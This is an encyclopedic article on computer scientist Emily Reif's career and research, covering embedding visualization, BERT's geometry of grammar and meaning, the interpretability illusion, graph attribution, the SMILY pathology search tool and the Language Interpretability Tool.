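# Emily Reif: career and research on understanding language models

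## From Brown University to Google and the University of Washington

Emily Reif is a computer science researcher who builds tools and runs studies that help people understand machine learning models, especially language models. She has worked as a software engineer at Google, in the People + AI Research group (PAIR). In April 2026 she was publishing from the University of Washington in Seattle. Her papers examine how language models store grammar and word meaning, what their training text contains, and how much their answers vary when they are asked the same thing many times.

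The terms "language model" and "embedding" recur throughout that work. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. After training, it can generate new text or turn existing text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, an image or some other item. Researchers treat these numbers as coordinates, so each item is a point in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions, and they expect similar items to lie close together. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Projector*, give the example of an engineer who embeds songs for a recommendation system. The engineer would hope to find "Stairway to Heaven" close to "Whole Lotta Love", another rock song, and far from "Let It Go", from the film *Frozen*.

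Most of Reif's papers are about interpretability or human-AI interaction, and many are about both. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces the outputs it does. Human-AI interaction is the study of how people use, understand and correct AI systems.

Her career is only partly documented. Her papers list her affiliation at the time, and a short Google profile describes her job at the company. Neither gives her degree, the dates she worked at Google or her position at the University of Washington.

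### Brown University

The song example comes from Reif's earliest listed paper, which introduced a web application for exploring embeddings. She gave Brown University as her affiliation, while her five co-authors were all at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. How she came to join the team is not on record, and her Brown e-mail address does not show whether she was an undergraduate, a graduate student or an employee.

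Her other project from Brown, on solar panels, is the only one on her publication list unrelated to understanding models or the people who use them. She did it with David Abel and others in the group of Michael Littman, a Brown computer scientist. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

The project started from a weakness in ordinary solar trackers. A tracker calculates where the sun is and points the panel straight at it. But a panel also collects diffuse light from the sky and light that bounces off the ground, and the second source varies a great deal: soil reflects about 17% of the light that falls on it, snow about 90%. Abel, Williams and colleagues, in *Bandit-Based Solar Panel Control* (2018), wrote the total light on the panel as

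R_t = R_d θ_d + R_f θ_f + R_r θ_r

where R_d, R_f and R_r are the direct, diffuse and reflected light, and each θ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the panel's angle. Pointing at the sun takes care of the first term only. Clouds, trees and neighboring panels complicate things further. The team proposed to let the controller learn good angles from the energy that the panel actually collects.

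They treated this as a contextual bandit problem. At each step, the controller receives either four numbers for the angles of the sun and the panel or a 16-by-16-pixel image of the sky. It then picks an orientation, and its reward is the energy collected. The framing suits the problem because the energy collected in the next few minutes depends on the panel's current angle and hardly at all on earlier choices. The algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the reward for every possible orientation, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and chooses the orientation with the highest total. The bonus makes the controller keep trying orientations it has little data on.

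In simulations of a panel that turns on one axis, LinUCB collected more energy than a standard tracker in Alaska, New Orleans and Australia, and less in Japan. The New Orleans figures add up to a gain of about 39%. Most of that gain came from direct rather than reflected sunlight, which is odd given the motivation for the work. Abel and colleagues' explanation is that the tracker minimizes an angle, which is only a stand-in for energy, while LinUCB maximizes energy itself. When the panel could turn on two axes, the tracker did somewhat better than LinUCB. An earlier version of the work, *Toward Improving Solar Panel Efficiency using Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Reif and colleagues, 2017), also had mixed results. In Australia, every learning method given the sun's true position beat the tracker, but in Iceland LinUCB did worse than a panel that never moved.

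The team then built a real panel and ran it on the roof of a Brown building for a week. Over three hours on September 9, 2017, LinUCB gathered about 77,100 joules and the tracker about 26,600. But the controllers took turns every thirty minutes, so a passing cloud could lower one controller's total, and the team wrote that the data supported "no valid conclusions". The simulations are the better evidence, though they left out the effect of weather on the light reaching the panel. Reif was second of four authors on the 2017 version, which covered only simulation, and fourth of five on the 2018 paper, which added the hardware.

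### Google and the PAIR group

By 2019 Reif was publishing regularly with Google researchers. Her dblp page, *Emily Reif*, lists one paper for 2018 and four for 2019. Two of the 2019 papers also appear on *Machine Learning*, a page where Martin Wattenberg, a visualization researcher and co-author of the 2016 paper, collects work he did with teams at Google. A shared paper doesn't prove employment, as the 2016 one shows. She probably joined Google between the rooftop experiment and these papers, but no source gives a date.

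On her Google Research profile page, *Emily Reif*, she calls herself a software engineer on the People and AI Research team and writes that she makes tools "for researchers, students, laypeople and other end users" who want to understand machine learning models. Her examples are the Embedding Projector, a paper on interpretability for language models, a project titled Waterfall of Meaning, and SMILY, a tool for pathologists. Although her title is an engineer's, most of the page is a list of research papers, and several of them report interviews or user studies as well as software.

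PAIR is a Google research group that studies how people interact with AI systems and builds software to help them do so. According to an undated notice on the archived page of Google's *Big Picture Group*, that older visualization team is now part of PAIR. The page also has a long list of papers and talks, most of them by Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, his long-standing research partner. The list includes Reif's first publication, the Embedding Projector paper, so that paper already belonged to the line of work she later continued at PAIR.

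That line of work predates the group. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Martin Wattenberg*, he and Viégas led IBM's Visual Communication Lab before Google. The lab created Many Eyes, a public platform for making visualizations. The two then founded a studio for media and consumer projects. Much of this work was visualization for people without technical training, and Reif's job description, which includes students and laypeople, fits the same tradition.

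### Her collaborators at Google

Viégas and Wattenberg were central among Reif's first co-authors, who also included Daniel Smilkov, lead author of the Embedding Projector paper, and Been Kim, an interpretability researcher. Reif worked with various members of this group on SMILY, which finds similar images of human tissue, and on a study of how medical decision-makers cope with an imperfect algorithm. Kim, Reif, Wattenberg and Samy Bengio also studied whether neural networks show the law of closure, the human tendency to see an incomplete figure as whole. Reif's language work began the same year with a study of Google's language model BERT, which she wrote with co-authors including Viégas, Wattenberg and Kim.

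Andy Coenen and Ann Yuan, who had also worked on the BERT study, became her most regular collaborators over the next three years. All three worked on the Language Interpretability Tool, a browser-based program for examining language models, in 2020, and on a 2021 paper that warned of an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. Daphne Ippolito joined them as they turned toward generating text. Reif's page in the ACL Anthology, a directory of publications on language processing, lists two of their joint papers from 2022. One is about rewriting a sentence in any style a user asks for, such as "make this melodramatic", and the other is about models that can fill a gap in a passage as well as continue it. The group also built Wordcraft, an editor for writing stories with a language model.

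During these years, Reif also worked with Benjamin Sanchez-Lengeling and Alex Wiltschko on graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input, whereas language models take text. Their 2020 paper with several colleagues tested attribution methods, which try to identify the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. For images and text, such tests usually depend on expensive and unreliable human judgment. For graphs, the team could create problems whose correct attributions a computer can work out, so it could measure each method's accuracy. In 2021 Reif, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wiltschko and Adam Pearce published an introduction to graph neural networks in the journal *Distill*.

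From 2023 her main collaborator was Minsuk Kahng, and her research shifted from models to their input and output text. They co-wrote four papers in two years. Crystal Qian co-wrote two of these, including an interview study of ten people at Google who work on data for language models. Lucas Dixon was the last author of a third, on LLM Comparator, a tool for comparing the answers of two models. During the same period Reif worked with Gregory Yauney and David Mimno on how a model's training data affects its performance. Her Google Research profile also lists a study of why models with safety training still answer some harmful requests, which found that a model's response depends heavily on the kind of user it infers it is talking to.

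Reif's papers have so many co-authors that it is hard to isolate what she did. Up to April 2024, dblp lists 21 titles under her name, counting a preprint and its published version as one. She is the first author of four, all about language, and the sole author of none. First authorship is also an imperfect guide to who did what, because the preprint of the BERT study lists Coenen first and Reif second, while the conference version lists Reif first and Coenen fifth.

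Reif is the twentieth of 67 authors on Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The report covers the training system, the model's results on hundreds of benchmarks, and analyses of bias, toxicity and memorized training data. The author list shows that she contributed to one of Google's largest language projects of the time, but gives very little indication of what she did. PaLM should therefore not count as evidence of her own research in the way that her four first-author papers do.

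### The University of Washington

In April 2026 Reif had a new affiliation, the University of Washington. Reif is the first author of *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GROVE, a tool that displays many answers to the same prompt as overlapping paths through a graph. All six authors give the university as their affiliation, and Reif's e-mail address is at its computer science department.

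However, her Google profile was still online in September 2026 and still placed her at Google. The paper is better evidence of her current affiliation, because the profile is undated, lists no publication later than 2024, and could easily have stayed up after she left. According to the paper, the university's ethics board approved the interviews that Reif and colleagues held with thirteen researchers, so at least part of the research was done through the university. She may still have a tie to Google, and her role at the university is unclear. She could be a doctoral student, a staff researcher or a visitor.

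Her two senior co-authors there come from the two fields that her work combines. Jeff Heer is a visualization researcher who, according to his curriculum vitae at the University of Washington, has held an endowed professorship in computer science since 2019 and co-founded the company Trifacta. In 2008, he wrote a book chapter on visualization and the web with Maneesh Agrawala and with Viégas and Wattenberg, who were perhaps Reif's first mentors. Whether that connection played any part in Reif's move is undocumented.

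Noah Smith works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A faculty listing, the Stroum Center for Jewish Studies' *Project Description*, describes him as Amazon Professor of Machine Learning at Washington and senior director of language-processing research at the Allen Institute for AI. Reif's other co-authors on the GROVE paper are Claire Yang, Jared Hwang and Deniz Nazar, none of whom appears among her co-authors in the bibliography up to 2024. With this new team, Reif continued a subject she had worked on at Google. The paper discusses earlier tools, including LLM Comparator, which she had worked on with Kahng and Dixon two years before.

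## How language models represent grammar and meaning

In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a language model that developers soon built into many programs that process text. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, which a second program uses for tasks such as answering a question or labeling a review as positive or negative. With a little extra training, the same BERT model could do well on many such tasks, so its numbers had to contain generally useful information about language, but it was much less clear what that information was.

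In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues looked for representations of grammar and word meaning in the language model BERT. Andy Coenen, Reif and Ann Yuan contributed equally, according to a note on the preprint.

BERT's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions). Apart from a marker for its position, "bark" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about dogs as in one about trees. BERT-base then passes the embeddings through 12 layers, each of which updates every token's embedding with information from the other tokens. The result is a context embedding, which represents the word as used in that sentence.

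The layers exchange this information through a mechanism called attention. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, and each head computes a number for every ordered pair of tokens. The number sets how much the first token's new embedding draws on the second token.

To find out what these numbers contain, researchers train a probe, a simple model that uses a network's internal numbers to predict something specific, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the numbers probably contain that information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the grammar itself, and researchers would then learn little about BERT from its success.

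### Grammar in attention and in embeddings

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a parse tree, which links every word except one to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the gates barks", a link joins "dog" directly to "barks", although three words stand between them. "Gates" is right next to "barks" but three links away in the tree, because the path goes from "gates" to "near" to "dog" to "barks".

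Coenen and colleagues first looked for these grammatical links in BERT's attention. They took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text, and collected 144 attention values for each ordered pair of words, one from each head in each layer. They used these values as input to what they called attention probes. One probe predicted whether two words were linked, with 85.8% accuracy. Half of its examples were linked pairs, so guessing would have scored 50%. A second probe predicted which of 30 types of link joined a linked pair. It scored 71.9%, whereas always choosing the most common type would have scored about 12%.

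The probe recognized some types of grammatical link far more often than others. It recognized 97% of the links between a preposition and its object, and 95% of those between a noun and a word like "the", but only 8% of the links to adverbial clauses, such as "because it rained" in "she left because it rained".

Both probes were linear, so they could only weight the attention values and add them up. They still did well, which is good evidence that attention carries grammatical information in an accessible form. But the team did not report a comparison with an untrained copy of BERT, which would have shown how much of the score came from simpler clues, such as how close together the two words were.

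Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, had already found something more surprising in the context embeddings. They trained a probe to transform the embeddings so that distances between words would match distances in the parse tree. If h_i and h_j are the context embeddings of two words and B is the transformation, then

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between the two words in the tree

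where ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line length. One transformation has to work for all sentences. Using only these distances, Hewitt and Manning rebuilt the trees of new sentences and got 82.5% of the links right with the best layer of BERT-large, the 24-layer version. Simply linking each word to the next one got 48.9% right, and a comparison network with an untrained layer reached 59.8%. Nobody had given BERT any parse trees during its training.

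Oddly, the formula uses squared distance. Hewitt and Manning found that this worked better than plain distance but left the reason for future work.

### Why the distance is squared

Coenen and colleagues proposed a mathematical answer. It starts from the fact that plain distance cannot fit most trees at all.

Plain distance can equal the number of steps between points in a tree only if the tree is a simple chain. Any tree that branches contains a point R joined to three others, A, B and C, which are each one step from R and two steps from one another. If plain distance matched these steps, A and B would be 2 apart and each 1 from R, so R would be exactly halfway between them on a straight line. R would also be exactly halfway between A and C. But then B and C would be the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

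With squared distance the problem disappears. The recipe is to put the root of the tree at 0 and to reach every other node from its parent by a step of length 1, in a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A chain of three nodes shows how it works:

- The root is at 0.
- The child is at e₁, or (1, 0).
- The grandchild is at e₁ + e₂, or (1, 1).

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from root to grandchild is 1² + 1² = 2, which is the number of steps between them. In any tree, a path of m steps between two nodes consists of m perpendicular moves of length 1, so the squared distance between the nodes is m. The three leaves from the problem above go to e₁, e₂ and e₃, and each pair has a squared distance of 2, as required.

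"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" proves that every tree with n nodes has a "Pythagorean embedding" in n − 1 dimensions, meaning that the squared distance between any two points equals the distance between their nodes in the tree. The mathematician Hiroshi Maehara had published an independent version of the theorem in 2013. Coenen and colleagues also showed that no power below 2 works for every tree, because a central node with enough leaves cannot be embedded that way. Powers above 2 do work, but the team knew of no simple way to describe the resulting shapes.

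In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a neural network doesn't need to find exactly perpendicular ones. It could get approximately the right distances by giving each word a random offset from its parent in the tree, without coordinating the offsets across the sentence.

These arguments make the square a natural choice, but they don't show that BERT's training led to it for this reason, and the authors say only that they "may explain" the geometry. BERT also departs systematically from a perfect Pythagorean embedding, in which every link has the same length. In BERT, the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for some types of link to 2.5 for others. PAIR offered two possible explanations in an online note about the theorem. BERT might represent something beyond the standard parse tree, with some links counting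 for more than others, or the differences might come from something unrelated to grammar, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence.

### Word meaning

To study meaning, the team first built a program that takes a word, finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it, and plots the word's context embedding from each sentence as a dot on a two-dimensional map. The dots for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the dots were also ordered in a way related to how many people died. The companion article *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, by Coenen, Reif and colleagues, gives the example of "class", which split into social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and equivalence classes in mathematics, among others.

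Reducing 768 dimensions to two can distort distances, so the team also ran a numerical test. They used text in which people had labeled the sense of each word, and averaged the context embeddings for each sense to get a central point, or centroid. They then identified a word's sense in a new sentence by finding the nearest centroid. If the word had not appeared in the labeled text, they chose its most common sense.

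This method got an F1 score of 71.1 (F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100), which in 2019 was slightly above the best published score. ELMo, an earlier language model, had scored 70.1 with the same procedure. Always guessing a word's most common sense, which ignores the sentence altogether, scored 64.8, so context added about six points.

The next step was to ask whether sense information sits in a particular part of the space. The team trained a probe to compress the embeddings into fewer dimensions while moving uses of the same sense together and different senses apart. As a control, they compressed the embeddings at random. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

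| Dimensions after compression | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no compression) | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained probe did as well as the full embeddings, while the random probe lost only about 1.5 points. Random compression preserves distances fairly well, so a high score after compression is not by itself a sign of a special subspace for meaning. The gap between the trained and random probes is real but modest evidence for one. It grows from half a point to more than four as the number of dimensions decreases.

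Reif and her coauthors conjectured that BERT represents grammar and meaning in different subspaces. This would explain how a word's position can carry information about both, much as a position on a map gives both longitude and latitude. Their probe and Hewitt and Manning's seemed to pick out roughly perpendicular directions. Reif and her coauthors described their evidence that BERT separates word senses "at a very fine level" as only suggestive, which is fair, since the finest distinctions, such as the number of deaths, appeared only in the visualizations.

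The last experiment tested whether context could push a word toward the wrong meaning. The team took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They joined each pair with "and", ran the result through BERT, and checked which sense's centroid the word was closer to. The word was closer to the wrong centroid 2.43% of the time in the separate sentences and 8.23% of the time in the joined ones. Adding a random sentence did not have this effect, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

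A human reader would hardly notice a conflict between the two uses of "went". Coenen and colleagues concluded that tokens absorb meaning from their neighbors regardless of where one statement ends and the next begins, which they saw as a possible weakness of attention-based models. Even so, more than nine in ten words stayed closer to the right sense than to the wrong one.

### The interpretability illusion

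Two years later, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) warned about a common method of interpreting a language model. Six of the seven researchers who wrote the BERT paper, including Reif, worked on it with Tolga Bolukbasi. They had set out to learn what individual neurons in BERT stand for. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final embedding of a sentence. The usual method is to run many sentences through the model, pick out the ten that give the neuron its highest values, and see what they have in common.

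The team used the same model to find the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in three datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, they reported events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they included characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat and a briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a neat but misleading explanation of the neuron.

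To see how common this was, the team asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were not just imagined. But the patterns changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns 82% of the time when the team replaced the neurons with random directions in the embedding space, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special.

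Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction differ from one dataset to the next. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbors that share a topic, even if that topic has nothing to do with the direction as a whole. The third is that people vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

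Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning across datasets. The team checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets. Because most trends found in one dataset don't hold up in the others, the team advised testing any interpretation on several datasets.

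The advice applies to some of the team's earlier work. The clusters for "die" also came from one source, Wikipedia, and depended on people reading sentences and naming what they shared. The advice applies less to the nearest-centroid test, because its sense labels existed before anyone looked at BERT's embeddings.

### Testing explanations against a known answer

A wrong explanation of a BERT neuron is hard to catch because nobody knows the right one. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) by testing attribution methods on graph problems with computable answers. Reif was the fourth of nine authors.

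Most of the inputs were molecules, treated as graphs of atoms joined by bonds. A model might have to predict whether a molecule contained a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. If the molecule did, the right explanation was the atoms in that ring or those groups. The team trained many graph neural networks and measured attribution accuracy on the best tenth, all of which got more than 95% of predictions right. A bad explanation was therefore unlikely to come from a model that had failed to learn the task.

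They scored each method on accuracy and on three other qualities:

- **Consistency:** whether accuracy stays similar across different well-performing models.
- **Stability:** whether it survives small changes to the molecule that don't affect the answer.
- **Faithfulness:** whether explanations get worse when the model does.

One test of faithfulness used deliberately misleading data. The labels recorded whether a molecule contained one structure, but a second structure appeared alongside it more and more often in the training examples. Models increasingly learned to rely on both, so a faithful method should highlight both, which would alert a researcher to the mistake.

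Class activation mapping (CAM) and integrated gradients performed best overall. CAM measures how much each atom's values in the last layer add to the final score. Integrated gradients starts from a blank version of the molecule and adds up the changes in the prediction as the blank version is gradually turned into the real one. The team recommended CAM where possible, but it works only with networks that combine all their nodes in a certain way at the end.

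Attention weights did poorly as explanations in the graph study, where Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues averaged them and treated the result as a direct measure of importance. This does not necessarily conflict with the success of the attention probe in BERT, because the probe learned how to combine 144 separate values and only had to show that they contained grammatical information. The graph study tested only averaged attention, on molecules and artificial graphs, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noted that other ways of using attention might do better. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested a simple gradient-based explanation on a range of graph models and found that it consistently beat a random choice of links for only a few of them.

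### Where research on geometry stands

BERT is now an old and small model, but researchers still use it to study grammar, and they have found similar geometry in its successors. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues trained Hewitt and Manning's kind of probe on five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). In all five, the probe's accuracy varied widely with the type of grammatical link. Two factors predicted most of the variation. The probe did worse when the linked words were far apart in the sentence, and when the words at the head of a given type of link were very diverse. Adverbial clauses, which the attention probe almost always missed in 2019, were again among the hardest.

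These results give some support to PAIR's suspicion that the distance between two words in a sentence affects the geometry, although Vigneaux and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy, not the length of the links. They also weaken the case that the tree in the embeddings is a purely abstract representation of grammar, since that distance should then matter much less.

Probes also can't show whether a model uses the information they detect to produce its answers. A model may even contain information that doesn't appear in its answer. *Who's asking?* (2024), the study Reif co-wrote on how a model's impression of the user affects its refusals, also found that a safety-tuned model's internal states could contain harmful content that its answer left out.

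*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended the geometric study of grammar to meaning. The researchers gave models short descriptions of structures such as family trees, metro maps and arrangements of objects. Their probe used the distance between the model's internal representations of two items to predict whether the items were related, and the direction from one to the other to predict how. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and true distances had a correlation of about 0.8, compared with close to zero in an untrained copy. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers shifted its internal representations along the directions the probe had found. This changed the probability of a correct answer, so those directions do affect the output.

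The method's scores dropped as the descriptions grew longer. For metro maps and for descriptions of who helps or follows whom, adding two items cut the score for the type of relation by more than half. The method also can't fit some structures into a flat space. On a family tree, for example, a mother's father and a father's mother are different people, but adding the directions for "mother" and "father" in either order leads to the same point.

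## Tools for inspecting models

The Embedding Projector, Reif's first listed project, works with embeddings of any kind. The later tools she worked on at Google were for narrower groups: pathologists, developers of language software, and teams that compare language models.

### Embedding Projector

Before building the Projector, Smilkov and colleagues talked informally with Google engineers and researchers about how they used embeddings. Many wanted to check a point's nearest neighbors, and several wanted to see large clusters and the overall shape of their data. They were also interested in meaningful directions. For example, subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman" gives a direction that roughly represents "female". The team knew of no tool that helped people find such directions.

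The user loads a file of embeddings into the Projector, a web page that plots them as labeled points in two or three dimensions. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to three always loses information, and the Projector launched with three methods for choosing what to keep.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to that one, and so on. The Projector computes ten of these directions, and the user picks two or three as axes. Picking the first ones shows as much of the spread as possible.

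The second method, t-SNE, starts from each point's close neighbors in the original space. It moves the points around on the map until those neighbors are close together there too, and gives much less weight to long distances. This makes it good at showing clusters.

With the third method, users make their own axis. They enter two search terms, and the program averages the points that match each term and draws a line through the two averages. *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, 2016) uses a collection of 35,000 common e-mail phrases to show the 100 nearest neighbors of "See attachments." along an axis from "yeah" to "yes". This axis roughly sorts the phrases from casual to formal.

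Clicking on a point shows its nearest neighbors and their distances. The user can also isolate a group of points and run PCA or t-SNE on that group alone, which often shows details that are hard to see in the full map.

All such maps can mislead. On a PCA map, two points that are far apart can land on the same spot if they differ only in a direction the map leaves out. The risk is greater with t-SNE because its clusters look clear. The method spreads out dense clusters and tightens loose ones, so a cluster's size on the map means little. Most of the gaps between clusters also mean little. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) analyzes the problem mathematically. It also cites evidence of the opposite error, where t-SNE failed to show well-separated clusters in real datasets.

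Rerunning a projection method doesn't always expose a mistake. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters and outliers in some datasets change between runs, but other maps stay extremely stable even when they are fitting noise. As an example of the harm, the paper cites a genome study that was criticized for a map that seemed to show well-defined clusters in data colored by self-reported race. The clusters were an artifact of UMAP, the method used to make the map, which is related to t-SNE.

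Smilkov and colleagues did not report a user test of the Projector, but Ren, Hohman and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Atlas*, call it one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind. They attribute this to its inclusion in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. TensorFlow's tutorial for it, *Visualizing Data using the Embedding Projector in TensorBoard*, was still online in May 2026. The Projector now also offers UMAP, and UMAP's *Interactive Visualizations* page includes thanks to Andy Coenen and the Projector team for this.

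Embedding Atlas, which Ren and colleagues built at Apple, is meant to remove what they call friction: time spent preparing data, slow performance on large datasets, and the difficulty of seeing other information next to the map. In their example, an analyst drags a file of about 200,000 wine reviews into the browser, which computes the embeddings, labels the clusters, and shows charts of country, price and score. The analyst then selects cheap wines with high scores and exports the list. The program can draw 4 million points at 60 frames per second. The evidence that it is easier to use is weaker, because it comes from two team members comparing its features with those of rival tools, not from a user study. It also uses UMAP by default, so its maps are faster and easier to explore but no less likely to show false clusters.

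Dblp lists Reif fourth of the Projector paper's six authors. Which parts of the program she designed or wrote is not on record.

### SMILY and the study of pathologists

Pathologists diagnose disease from images of tissue, which can be 100,000 pixels wide and high. A tumor 100 pixels across covers a millionth of such an image. Written records usually describe the whole image, so a text search may find the right image but not the right spot.

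Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019), in *Similar Image Search for Histopathology*, built SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which lets pathologists search with an image. The pathologist selects a region, and a neural network turns it into an embedding of 128 numbers. SMILY then finds the patches of tissue with the closest embeddings in its database. The network trained on about 500 million pictures of things like dogs, trees and manufactured objects, none of which showed tissue. During training, it received three pictures at a time, two of the same kind of thing and one of another, and learned to place the matching pair closer together.

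SMILY worked fairly well on tissue. For prostate images, its first five results included at least one with the same type of structure as the query 63.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for SIFT, an older way of describing images, and 28.3% for random results. In a second test, pathologists graded results without knowing which came from SMILY and which were random. SMILY averaged 62.1% for matching structures, compared with 26.8% for the random results.

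These tests used only 60 slides. Hegde and colleagues also expected a program built for a single task, such as counting dividing cells, to do that task better. A harder problem is that "similar" has no fixed meaning. Two images may match in organ, stain or cancer grade, and the program can't determine which of these matters to the doctor.

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, tried to solve this by letting doctors steer the search. They worked with three pathologists over several months and added three main controls:

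- **Region:** the doctor crops the image to the part that matters, and SMILY searches again with that part.
- **Example:** the doctor marks good results, and SMILY searches from the average of their embeddings.
- **Concept:** the doctor moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

The sliders depend on meaningful directions in the embedding space, which the Projector's users had also been looking for. Two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each concept. A simple classifier then found the direction V that best separated images with the concept from images without it. If q is the embedding of the doctor's image and s is the slider setting, SMILY searches from

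q′ = q + sV

Twenty labeled images were enough to find almost the same direction as the full set. In blind ratings on a seven-point scale, the sliders raised the presence of the chosen concept from 2.6 to 5.4. They sometimes brought in other things too. For example, at its maximum setting, the fused-glands slider returned some images of harmless connective tissue, whose small dots look like heavily fused glands.

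The main study compared SMILY and its new controls with an ordinary page of results ranked by similarity. Twelve pathologists each examined six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed, three with each version. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Rating | SMILY with controls | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort required | 2.8 | 3.3 |
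| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust in the system's ability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All twelve doctors preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". The controls made them trust the system more, but the team found no significant difference in the accuracy of their diagnoses. With so few doctors and images, the study could have missed a small effect in either direction, and Cai and colleagues wrote that only a full clinical trial could detect one. The comparison also can't show which control helped most, because one version had all of them and the other had none.

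The pathologists also used the controls in a way the team had not planned. When a result surprised them, they wondered whether the algorithm had made a mistake or detected something they had missed. To find out, they cropped out the feature they suspected and searched again. This gave them some idea of how the search worked without any written explanation.

The same freedom can mislead a doctor, who may keep adjusting the search until it shows cases of one disease and then take the results as confirmation of that diagnosis. One participant worried about this, and Cai and colleagues suggested that future systems could point out searches the doctor has not tried.

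Reif was second of eleven authors on this study and fifth of fourteen on the original SMILY paper.

### Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets developers change a text and run the model again, much as the pathologists tested SMILY by changing an image and searching again. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues designed it for people who build or study language models (*The Language Interpretability Tool*, 2020). The user writes a short script that loads a model and a set of examples, and LIT opens in a browser. Its panels include a table of the examples, a map of their embeddings similar to the Projector's, accuracy figures, and explanations of individual predictions. When the user selects examples in one panel, the others update to match.

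Suppose the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. To find its mistakes, the user opens a grid that sorts the reviews by correct and predicted label, and clicks on the negative reviews that the model labeled positive. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) show one such review, in which the word "laughable" seems to have raised the positive score. They identified the word's influence with a salience map, which colors each word by its estimated influence on the prediction. Perhaps the model had linked "laughable" to good comedies.

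A salience map is only an estimate, so the next step is to test it. Following PAIR's *UI Guide*, the user would replace "laughable" with a word such as "terrible" in LIT's editor and add the new sentence to the dataset. Pinning the original then shows the two predictions side by side. If the positive score drops sharply, "laughable" probably contributed to the mistake. The user can also replace the word in every review that contains it, to see whether the model makes the same mistake elsewhere.

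Tenney and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether a model really handled negation. The model had correctly classified all 56 reviews containing "not". They chose the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" instead made it mildly positive. Both changes make sense, so the model passed the test, at least on this sentence.

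Other errors appear only when the user compares groups. The team loaded a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, and selected sentences about jobs held mostly by men. When the pronoun referred to the person with the job, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

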